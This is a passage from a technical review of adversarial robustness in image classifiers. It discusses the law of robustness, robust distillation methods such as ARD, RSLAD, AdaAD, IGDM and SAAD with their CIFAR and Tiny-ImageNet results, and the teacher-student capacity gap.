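The best-known result is a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A function with a small constant is smooth, and small changes to its input cannot move its output far. The theorem has three main assumptions:

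- the network has $p$ parameters of bounded size, and its output varies smoothly with them;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them (the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions);
- the labels contain noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, that the inputs do not determine.

Suppose a network's average squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $m$, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

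$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The network needs about $nd$ parameters to fit the labels with a Lipschitz constant near 1, but only about $n$ to fit them without regard to smoothness.

The argument is short if the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the network must match them all. By isoperimetry, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cluster, so it cannot output both +1 and −1 often, and the rarer of the two has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Matching $n$ random labels requires the rarer value on about half the inputs, which has probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them matches all the labels is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Bubeck and Sellke also give a construction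 with $n(d+1)$ parameters that fits the data smoothly, so there is little room to improve the bound in general.

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $d$ set to the actual number of pixel values and to two smaller values. It leaves out all constants, logarithms and the noise factor, and it assumes that inputs have a length of about 1.

| Network | $d$ = 3,072 | $d$ = 512 | $d$ = 40 |
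|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Whether the theorem explains why small networks are fragile depends heavily on $d$, as the difference between the first column and the other two shows. The strength of isoperimetry depends on the number of independent directions in which inputs vary, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Prach and Lampert found that 512 directions carried about 98% of the variation in CIFAR-10. Bubeck and Sellke cite even lower estimates, which allow for curved surfaces, of slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. A ResNet-18 has more than $nd$ parameters if the effective dimension is below about 220. The right value of $d$ is uncertain, partly because data confined to a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension.

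Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters, a fair match for such a loose argument. For ImageNet, they predicted that good robust networks would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, one or two orders of magnitude more than the robust networks of the time had. That prediction assumes an effective dimension of a thousand or more. With the estimate of 40 from the same paper, the law would require only about 560 million parameters for 14 million images, and networks of that size already existed.

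The factor $d$ also depends on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and proves only a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this bound is 0.07, which imposes no constraint.

The hidden constants matter just as much. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proves a version with every constant written out, including a factor of 1/512. Even with the most favourable noise and Gaussian inputs, the ResNet-18's bound falls from 3.7 to less than 0.004. Any function that outputs +1 at one point of length 1 and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so this bound rules out nothing. Peter's version also needs enough data for the noise level. For a two-class problem with 50,000 pictures and 95% confidence, it applies only if noise has flipped at least 22% of the labels. Peter did not try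 to optimize the constants, and a sharper proof could improve them, but so far the first column of the table is a scaling rule whose absolute values nobody has proved.

A Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because it is the steepest slope anywhere, and a classifier's output jumps from one class to another. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) replaces it with a measure of stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This is also closer to what robust accuracy measures. According to Peter's summary, a classifier that fits all its training labels has an average distance of at most order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$, provided that $p$ is at least $n$. This limit shrinks in proportion to the parameter count, whereas the Lipschitz bound changes with its square root.

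### Robustness on new inputs

Except for Nakkiran's results on constructed tasks, all the bounds so far concern the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, compare the network size needed for robustness on training data with the size needed on new data. If the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the two classes, a network with about $nd$ nonzero weights can robustly fit any training set. They prove that robust accuracy on new inputs may require a size that grows exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

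The construction places points slightly above or below a grid on a flat surface in $d$-dimensional space. The pattern is arbitrary, and each point's label is the side it is on. Without an attack, a linear classifier can read the label from one coordinate and is always right. An attacker can erase the small displacement, so a robust classifier has to store a separate label for every grid position. With $K$ positions along each axis of the grid, there are $K^{d-1}$ labels. Networks that are too small misclassify at least a fixed share of attacked inputs, however weak the attack.

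For $d$ = 3,072 and a grid spacing of 0.2, the bound is around $10^{358}$ parameters, ignoring constant factors. The largest teacher and the smallest student both fall short of that by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the theorem cannot explain a difference between them. More data would hardly help, because the label at one grid position doesn't help predict the label at the next.

Real photographs have more structure than this. Li and colleagues therefore also study data on a $k$-dimensional surface, with attacks confined to that surface, and find that the required network size is exponential in $k$ instead. For $k$ = 40 and the same spacing, their lower bound drops from $10^{358}$ to less than one parameter. They conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks. But on CIFAR-10, extra training pictures bring large gains at a fixed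 network size, which suggests that expressive power is at most part of the reason.

### From the theorems to a compressed network

The law of robustness covers only networks that fit the noise in their labels, so it is not a reliable forecast of robust accuracy. Its bound rises with the number of training images. For the RobustBench network with 12.55 million parameters, training on 100 million generated images instead of the ordinary 50,000 raises $\sqrt{nd/p}$ from 3.5 to about 156. If the bound predicted robust accuracy, this network would be far more fragile than a similar one trained on the 50,000 images, but it is more robust. This does not contradict the theorem, because a network that small almost certainly does not fit the noise in 100 million labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network fits the noise would avoid the law, and they cite the early-stopping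 results of Rice and colleagues as support.

The distance measures also differ. The law uses straight-line distance, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255 per pixel value. Changes within that limit can add up to a straight-line distance of 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Borji read the trend in his undefended networks as support for the law, but noted the same mismatch. Even enough parameters would not guarantee robustness. Peter describes earlier work in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay fragile at every size.

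The theorems show that robustness can require far more capacity than accuracy does, and that for some tasks no training method can compensate for too little capacity. This is consistent with the robustness gains measured in larger networks. But no theorem shows that robustness on CIFAR-10 requires a network larger than a ResNet-18, or even a MobileNetV2.

The counting argument behind the law also applies to compressed networks. For a pruned network, Bubeck and Sellke replace $p$ with the number of surviving weights, times a logarithmic factor for the choice of which weights to keep. At 90% sparsity this raises the ResNet-18's figure from 3.7 to nearly 12, ignoring the logarithmic factor. A quantized network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits each can represent at most $2^{bp}$ functions, so in this argument removing half the bits has the same effect as removing half the weights.

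The law also applies to distilled students, because it holds simultaneously for every function the student can represent, whether the student's weights were learned from labels or from a teacher. Bubeck and Sellke calculate that a larger teacher could improve the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor. A teacher can still help the student find a better function among those it can already represent.

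## What distillation passes to a small student

Distillation does not enlarge a student, so any robustness it adds must come from better weights. The version that takes the least computation is ordinary distillation with a robust teacher, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images and never trains on attacks. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Under the PGD-20 attack, a ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy and its MobileNetV2 student had 38.21%. A student distilled from a teacher with no robustness had none either.

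Much less robustness transferred from larger teachers. An adversarially trained WRN-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 45.75%, slightly higher than the ResNet-18's, but its MobileNetV2 student scored only 5.46%. That student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's. On CIFAR-100, a WRN teacher with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%. Training a student to match its teacher on clean images constrains its outputs on those images, but the outputs can still change sharply under the small perturbations used in adversarial examples.

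### One training step

The remedy was to attack the student during distillation, which Goldblum and colleagues called Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). Each training step has four parts. The settings below come from a later method by Zi and colleagues.

1. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes class probabilities for a batch of 128 clean pictures.
2. The trainer shifts each picture by a tiny random amount and takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the student, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.
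3. The student computes its probabilities for the attacked pictures, and a loss measures how far these are from the teacher's probabilities for the clean ones.
4. The trainer updates the student's weights once to reduce that loss.

One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 391 such steps, and Zi and colleagues made 300 passes. The attack targets the current student, so the attacked pictures change as its weights do. With ARD, the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the 44.46% of its ResNet-18 teacher.

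### The losses of ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM

Later methods differ mainly in the loss they use for the attack and the loss they use to compare the student with the teacher. In the table, $T$ and $S$ are the outputs of the teacher and the student, $y$ is the true label, $\delta$ is the change the attack makes, and $\alpha$ divides the weight between clean and attacked images. The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence varies between papers. The table puts the teacher first, as Lee and Chung do, and leaves out temperatures.

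| Method | The attack maximizes | The student's update minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x+\delta), y)$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x+\delta))$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x+\delta))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x+\delta))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,S(x+\delta))$ | $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,S(x+\delta))$ |
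| IGDM | the loss of the method it joins, usually AdaAD | that method's loss $+\;\lambda\,D\big(T(x+\delta)-T(x-\delta),\; S(x+\delta)-S(x-\delta)\big)$ |

In most of the ARD and AdaAD experiments $\alpha$ is 1, which removes the term for clean pictures.

ARD still uses the true label to guide the attack. Zi and colleagues argued that a label naming one class leaves out part of what the robust teacher has learned, and their Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) replaces the true label with the teacher's probabilities everywhere. They found that RSLAD did not need a temperature and worked best when attacked pictures had five times the weight of clean ones.

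Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, objected that RSLAD uses the same target for every permitted version of a picture. Suppose the teacher rates a clean picture 70% cat and 20% dog, and a small change to the picture moves those figures to 55% and 35%. RSLAD still trains the student to answer 70% and 20% for the changed picture, which makes the student's answers vary less than the teacher's and lowers clean accuracy. AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher's answer for the changed picture, 55% and 35%. Its attack searches for the version on which student and teacher disagree most, whether or not the student is wrong there.

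With a WRN-34-20 teacher at 57.71%, a ResNet-18 student reached 85.58% clean accuracy with AdaAD and 83.52% with RSLAD. Robust accuracy rose from 48.66% to 51.37%. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD improved clean accuracy by a similar amount, but its robust accuracy was one point lower than RSLAD's.

The AdaAD attack maximizes disagreement between student and teacher rather than the student's error, so it also works with a much wider search. When Huang and colleagues let the training attack change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, the same student reached 54.23% robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With the other methods they tried, robust accuracy fell below 40% at that setting.

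Training with AdaAD is slow because the attack has to compute gradients through the large teacher at every step. At the speeds Lee and Chung measured on one graphics card, 200 passes over CIFAR-10 take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD and 163 with AdaAD. AdaAD also needs nearly six times as much memory as ARD or RSLAD.

The fourth method adds information about slopes. Two networks can give the same output at a point and still respond differently to a further change. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, wanted the student to match the teacher's input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value. They found that matching gradients directly was ineffective, so their Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM) uses a shortcut. Robust networks are almost linear over short distances. For three robust CIFAR-100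 teachers under random noise of size 8/255, a straight-line approximation missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. For a nearly linear network,

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\nabla S(x)^{\top}\delta$$

so matching these differences between student and teacher matches their slopes along the direction of the attack.

Matching the teacher's slopes improved robustness about as much as matching its soft labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 given plain adversarial training with true labels reached 41.12% robust accuracy. Adding only the IGDM term, with a WRN-34-10 teacher whose own robust accuracy was 56.94%, raised that to 49.63%. ARD, which uses the teacher's soft labels, reached 49.49%. ARD and IGDM together gave 50.20%, so the two kinds of information overlap heavily. The best combination was AdaAD with IGDM, at 54.02%.

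Other methods match statistics of whole batches. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*, argue that matching picture by picture misses how the network's internal features vary across a set of pictures. As motivation, they plot robust accuracy against the difference in feature variance between attacked and clean pictures, and accuracy falls as the difference grows. But they produced the points by raising the attack limit from 2/255 to 12/255, and a stronger attack would affect both quantities even if neither caused the other. Their comparison between networks at the same limits is more persuasive. An RSLAD student showed a larger variance difference than its teacher and was less robust.

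### Where RSLAD's gain comes from

Zi and colleagues tested their two changes separately and trained ARD for the same 300 passes as RSLAD. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-18 student with a WRN-34-10 teacher.

| | ARD's matching loss | RSLAD's matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| ARD's attack | 49.70% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD's attack | 50.35% | 51.49% |

Changing only the matching loss adds 0.24 points, changing only the attack adds 0.65, and changing both adds 1.79. Lee and Chung later trained ResNet-18 students three times per method and found standard deviations of up to 0.57 points, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance, but the 1.79-point gain is probably real.

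A second experiment kept RSLAD's losses and changed the source of the soft labels. Labels from the robust teacher gave 51.49%. Smoothed labels, which move some probability from the correct class to the others by a fixed rule, gave 47.88%. Labels from an ordinary, non-robust teacher gave 42.87%, which is worse than the 45.83% from plain adversarial training with no teacher. The benefit of soft labels therefore depends on their source, since the student gains most from probabilities that a robust network has learned and is harmed by those of an ordinary teacher.

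Which picture the teacher labels also matters. Zi and colleagues tried using the teacher's output on the attacked picture, $T(x+\delta)$, in both the attack and the matching loss. These are the AdaAD losses as written, yet robust accuracy dropped to 49.83% and clean accuracy fell from 83.38% to 79.04%, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The two experiments may have differed in whether the attack followed gradients through the teacher, a feature of AdaAD that Huang and colleagues stress. When Lee and colleagues ran both methods with the same 56.94% teacher, robust accuracy was 52.13% with RSLAD and 52.79% with AdaAD, so AdaAD's advantage looks small at the usual attack limit.

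Much of the gain does not require a teacher larger than the student. When Zi and colleagues used a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 to teach another ResNet-18, the student reached 50.75%, compared with the teacher's 49.23%. This was two thirds of the improvement from the WRN-34-10 teacher. Huang and colleagues similarly used AdaAD with a teacher of the same architecture to raise a ResNet-18 from 47.69% to 49.61%.

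Distillation also seems to protect against robust overfitting, at least with this teacher. Over 300 passes, TRADES fell from a peak of 49.50% to 47.59%, while RSLAD fell only from 51.49% to 51.32%. Distillation therefore helps a developer who keeps the final weights more than one who keeps the best checkpoint.

### Results with moderately robust teachers

The main results of Zi and colleagues date from 2021, when 53.08% was a respectable robust accuracy for a teacher. Their CIFAR-10 teacher was the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues had trained with TRADES, and their CIFAR-100 teacher was a WRN-70-16. The last three columns apply the measures defined at the start, using a student trained with TRADES as the baseline without a teacher.

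| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES alone | RSLAD | Robustness gap | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 53.08% | 49.23% | 51.49% | 1.6 points | 97% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 53.08% | 47.17% | 50.17% | 2.9 points | 95% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 30.03% | 23.94% | 26.70% | 3.3 points | 89% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 30.03% | 24.16% | 26.12% | 3.9 points | 87% | 33% |

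In the first row, the distilled ResNet-18 keeps 97% of the robustness of a network four times its size, but a ResNet-18 trained alone already had 93%. The gap closed, which excludes what the student achieves alone, is lower for the smaller student and for the harder dataset. The 33% in the last row is measured against TRADES. Plain adversarial training gave that MobileNetV2 slightly higher robustness, 24.71%, and against that baseline RSLAD closed 27% of the gap.

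Huang and colleagues did not reproduce RSLAD's advantage on the ResNet-18. It scored 48.45% and 48.66% with two teachers, just below their 49.21% for TRADES. They trained for 200 passes instead of 300, left out the term for clean images, and used different teachers. Lee and colleagues later got 52.13% from RSLAD, so the method evidently can work, but its benefit is only a few points and changing the training setup can erase it.

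Later methods did somewhat better with teachers of similar strength. AdaAD with the wide search reached 54.23%, which is 94% of its teacher's robust accuracy and closes 59% of the gap. AdaAD with IGDM reached 54.02%, which is 95% of its teacher's figure and closes 70% of the gap, though its TRADES baseline was weaker, at 47.09%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that reached 53.89% with a teacher at 54.28%, compared with 50.74% for TRADES alone.

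### Results with much stronger teachers

Since then the best large networks have improved far more than their students. Lee and Chung distilled from several leading networks on RobustBench, including the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), combines AdaAD and IGDM and gives more weight to attacked pictures that the teacher is uncertain about. They also used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel pictures, with a close variant of ResNet-18 as the student. The accuracies are averages over three runs, and the three measures are for SAAD.

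| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES alone | RSLAD | SAAD | Robustness gap | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.71% | 46.46% | 44.42% | 50.34% | 23.4 points | 68% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 73.71% | 46.50% | 42.56% | 49.88% | 23.8 points | 68% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 42.66% | 22.32% | 22.66% | 27.58% | 15.1 points | 65% | 26% |
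| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 31.30% | 13.33% | 21.42% | 23.42% | 7.9 points | 75% | 56% |

With the strongest CIFAR-10 teacher, RSLAD and the five other existing methods that Lee and Chung tested left both students less robust than training with TRADES and no teacher. Of those five, IGDM came closest on the ResNet-18, at 44.94%. Only SAAD improved on TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, every distillation method beat TRADES by more than four points.

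The three measures rank the datasets differently because the student's robustness without distillation varies by dataset. CIFAR-100 has the lowest retention, yet SAAD closed nearly twice as much of the gap there as on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, TRADES alone gave the ResNet-18 63% of the teacher's robust accuracy, and distillation added about five points to reach 68%. TRADES alone gave it 52% on CIFAR-100 and 43% on Tiny-ImageNet.

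Clean accuracy survives distillation better than robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 90% of its teacher's clean accuracy (84.27% against 93.68%) and 68% of its robust accuracy. A variant called SAAD-C, which adds a term for clean images, raised clean accuracy to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Part of SAAD's lead over older methods comes from weight averaging, which the older methods in the main comparison do not use. The trainer keeps a running average of the weights late in training and uses it as the finished network. Lee and Chung tested the effect of averaging with another teacher, a WRN-28-10 at 63.38%. Averaging alone raised IGDM from 44.76% to 48.18% and RSLAD from 40.57% to 46.60%, while SAAD had 50.35%. Averaging therefore accounted for about 60% of SAAD's lead over IGDM, leaving 2.2 points.

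The students from that experiment show no sign of gradient masking. The SAAD student had 58.61% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, well above its 50.35% under AutoAttack. The SAAD student was much less robust outside its training conditions. Its robust accuracy was 35.36% on images from shifted datasets and 27.19% against six types of attack not used in training, compared with 30.40% and 24.83% for the IGDM student.

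### How the baseline changes the verdict

The same ResNet-18, trained with TRADES on the same dataset, has 49.23% robust accuracy in one paper and 46.46% in the other. This difference of under three points considerably changes how much of the gap distillation appears to close. The table shows the gap closed by the 2021 RSLAD student and the SAAD student, recalculated with three published figures for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

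| Baseline | RSLAD, teacher at 53.08% | SAAD, teacher at 73.71% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, 40.85% | 87% | 29% |
| TRADES in the later paper, 46.46% | 76% | 14% |
| TRADES in the older paper, 49.23% | 59% | 4.5% |

SAAD closes less than a twentieth of the gap when the baseline is the older TRADES figure. That fraction would be negative if the baseline were the 58.50% network, which trained on generated images without a teacher.

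The two TRADES figures most likely differ because they come from different checkpoints. Lee and Chung report 40.85% for plain adversarial training, almost exactly the 40.99% that Zi and colleagues measured at the end of a 300-pass run, whose best checkpoint reached 44.73%. If Lee and Chung do report final weights, then the results for their baselines and the older distillation methods in their comparison include the full drop in robustness from robust overfitting.

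Early stopping would remove much of SAAD's advantage. With the 73.71% teacher, the PGD-20 accuracy of an RSLAD student fell by 5.44 points between its peak and the end of training, while that of a SAAD student fell by 0.93. Adding these losses back to the published PGD-20 figures gives roughly 52.6% for RSLAD and 54.3% for SAAD, which reduces SAAD's lead from six points to under two. The estimate is rough because the losses and the accuracies may come from different runs. It suggests that SAAD mainly prevents a decline late in training and adds less to the best robustness the student can reach.

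Student accuracy has barely changed, from 51.49% for the 2021 RSLAD student to 50.34% for the SAAD student of the strongest teacher. Retention fell from 97% to 68% almost entirely because the teacher's accuracy rose by 20 points.

### Generated pictures and larger datasets

The students in these comparisons trained only on the datasets' original images, with random crops and flips. The strongest teachers also trained on generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their WRN-94-16 on 500 million samples, ten thousand times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The 23-point gap between that teacher and its student therefore reflects a difference in data as well as size.

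The WRN-28-10 at 63.38% gives a rough idea of how much the data matter. It scores 4.9 points higher than the 58.50% network, which also trained on generated pictures, and 13.0 points higher than its own SAAD student, which is only slightly smaller than the 58.50% network. The difference between these two gaps, about eight points, is what the student might gain from generated pictures, though the training recipes differ too.

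A student can train on generated pictures with any of the four pairs of losses, because the teacher can supply probabilities for any picture. Training the same small network on the same generated pictures with and without a teacher would show how much of the gap the teacher closes, apart from the benefit of the extra data.

The results also cover a narrow range of sizes and datasets. The smallest of these students, MobileNetV2, has about 2.3 million parameters, and many sensors can only fit much smaller networks. Lee and Chung leave ImageNet to later work. Their Tiny-ImageNet result is encouraging because distillation closed more than half of the gap, but the TRADES baseline was only 13.33%, and a stronger baseline could shrink the gain as much as one did on CIFAR-10.

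## Whether larger teachers make better students

Some of the most robust teachers on RobustBench have produced some of the least robust students. The usual explanation is the capacity gap, which is the difference between the ranges of functions that the teacher and the student can represent. If a student cannot imitate a network much larger than itself, past some point a bigger and better teacher will make the student worse. The idea comes from ordinary distillation, where there is no attacker, and even there the evidence is mixed.

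### Large teachers in ordinary distillation

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. One of their students was a WRN-16-1 with only 0.17 million parameters. The table gives error rates on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with student figures averaged over five runs.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.75% |
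| WRN-16-1 | 8.75% | 8.18% |
| WRN-16-2 | 6.27% | 7.61% |
| WRN-16-3 | 5.34% | 7.68% |
| WRN-16-4 | 4.96% | 7.73% |
| WRN-16-8 | 4.41% | 8.03% |

Every teacher helped. The benefit was greatest with a teacher about four times the student's size. With the WRN-16-8, the most accurate teacher, the benefit was more than a third smaller. The differences in benefit among the WRN-16-2, WRN-16-3 and WRN-16-4 are within the variation between runs, but the drop from the WRN-16-2 to the WRN-16-8 is about twice that variation.

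On ImageNet, no teacher helped at first. A ResNet-18 student had 30.24% error when trained alone, and 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95% with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 teachers. Cho and Hariharan then stopped the distillation partway and finished the training on true labels only. All the distilled students beat the one trained alone, but the smallest teacher still gave the lowest error (29.01%) and a ResNet-152 teacher gave the highest (29.45%).

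They considered two explanations: the student might imitate a large teacher well but gain no accuracy from it, or it might be unable to imitate the teacher. To distinguish these, they measured how often student and teacher gave different answers. On test pictures, the WRN-16-1 student disagreed with a WRN-16-3 teacher 6.32% of the time and with a WRN-16-8 teacher 7.01% of the time, and they concluded that the student lacked capacity. On the training pictures, however, the rates were 1.70% and 1.69%. A student too small to represent the larger teacher's function should have disagreed with it more on those pictures too. For their other student, a deeper WRN-28-1, disagreement on training pictures rose only slightly with the larger teacher, from 0.23% to 0.31%.

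The length of a teacher's training, and not only its number of parameters, seems to affect how well its student does. A 250-layer teacher trained for 200 passes through the data gave the WRN-16-1 an error of 8.79%, no better than training without a teacher. Stopping the same teacher's training after 50 passes left its number of parameters unchanged and raised its own error from 5.27% to 6.89%, but lowered the student's to 8.26%. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where a 28-layer teacher was most useful to a five-layer student after 80 of its 200 passes.

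Overconfidence is another possible explanation, because a more accurate teacher's soft labels tend to carry less information. Cho and Hariharan rejected it because raising the temperature from 4 to 20 did not help in their standard ImageNet runs. But in the runs that stopped distillation early, students of the larger teacher no longer did worse at the higher temperature. Students of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 teachers both had 29.00% error, compared with 29.01% and 29.35% at the lower temperature.

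### Teacher assistants

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, saw the same rise and fall in a two-layer student's accuracy as the teacher grew from four to ten layers. They proposed using the large teacher to train a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, which then trains the student. The two networks in each step are closer in size, and the assistant's soft labels may also be less confident than the teacher's.

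With a ten-layer teacher and a four-layer assistant, the two-layer student reached 73.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.57% when distilled directly from the teacher and 70.16% when trained without one. On ImageNet, a ResNet-14 reached 67.36% with an assistant and 66.60% without. Across five comparisons between distillation with and without an assistant, the assistant added 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Each figure is the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings, so some of these gains may be luck.

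Mirzadeh and colleagues write that an assistant of any size improves on direct distillation, but their CIFAR-100 results do not fully support this. The two-layer student reached 44.57% accuracy with direct distillation, and 44.28%, 44.57% and 44.92% with assistants of eight, six and four layers. The best assistant was usually the one with accuracy, not size, about midway between the student's and the teacher's. Longer chains of assistants helped a little more, and the chain that used every available size did best.

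Cho and Hariharan also tried distilling through an intermediate network and found no benefit. A WRN-16-1 had 8.03% error when it learned directly from a WRN-16-8, and 7.99% when a WRN-16-3 came in between. It had 7.68% error when it learned from a WRN-16-3 that had trained without a teacher. The distilled WRN-16-3 was more accurate than the one trained without a teacher (4.80% error against 5.34%) but taught the student less well. On CIFAR-100, Mirzadeh and colleagues found instead that distilled intermediate networks taught better than ones trained from scratch. Their students were much weaker than Cho and Hariharan's, which may explain the disagreement.

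*Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) describes a later variant in which the student learns from the teacher and all the assistants at once, rather than through a strict chain. Training randomly cuts some of these connections to limit overfitting.

### Teacher quality in language models

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the capacity gap on a much larger scale. They used language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model by its cross-entropy on unseen text, where lower is better.

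One set of experiments fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and training data within a given computing budget. These affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. A small teacher trained on a lot of text and a large teacher trained on less produced equally good students if the two teachers were equally good at prediction.

The capacity gap still appeared. As teachers improved, students improved at first and then got worse, and the divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities grew throughout. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a network can represent and how well its training can find them, so a difference in size is one special case.

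*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes a simpler rule, in which the student's size alone determines the best teacher size. If Busbridge and colleagues are right, such a rule can hold only among teachers with similar training, since more data can make a small teacher as good as a large one.

### Robust saturation

In the adversarial case, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distil six teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are robust accuracies, and the student's come from its best checkpoint.

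| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | −1.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% | −0.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% | −0.3 points |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 1.6 points |
| WRN-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% | 6.4 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | 6.9 points |

Zi and colleagues called this pattern robust saturation. They concluded that students do best with a moderately large teacher, because a bigger one is too complex for them to learn from.

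The pattern is weaker than its name suggests. The gap in the last column widens mostly because the teachers improve, and all six students lie within 1.3 points of each other. Excluding the WRN-34-10 student, they lie within 0.6 points, about the variation that Lee and Chung found between repeated runs. Under PGD-20, the WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 students are nearly equal, at 55.94% and 55.85%.

The first four teachers are TRADES networks, while the two largest came from Gowal and colleagues. The students get worse exactly where the source of the teachers changes, so a different training recipe could explain the drop just as well as size.

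Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, accept the capacity-gap explanation but attribute part of the problem to the loss. They argue that copying the teacher's output on one picture at a time, as existing methods require, is too hard for a much smaller network. For each picture, the true label and a network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions form a triangle, and they add a loss term that trains the student to match the teacher's angle at the true label. They hope this angle captures how a robust network responds to attack in general, so that it will transfer from any teacher.

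One experiment compared four teachers for a ResNet-18 student, training for only 50 epochs. When the teacher grew from a WRN-34-10 to a WRN-70-16, the student's robust accuracy fell from 46.45% to 40.14% with RSLAD and from 44.73% to 39.25% with ARD, but only from 47.76% to 47.43% with MMARD.

The short training probably exaggerates the problem for RSLAD. Zi and colleagues trained for 300 passes with a WRN-70-16 of almost the same robustness and saw a drop of 1.2 points instead of 6.3. Students may need longer to learn from some teachers.

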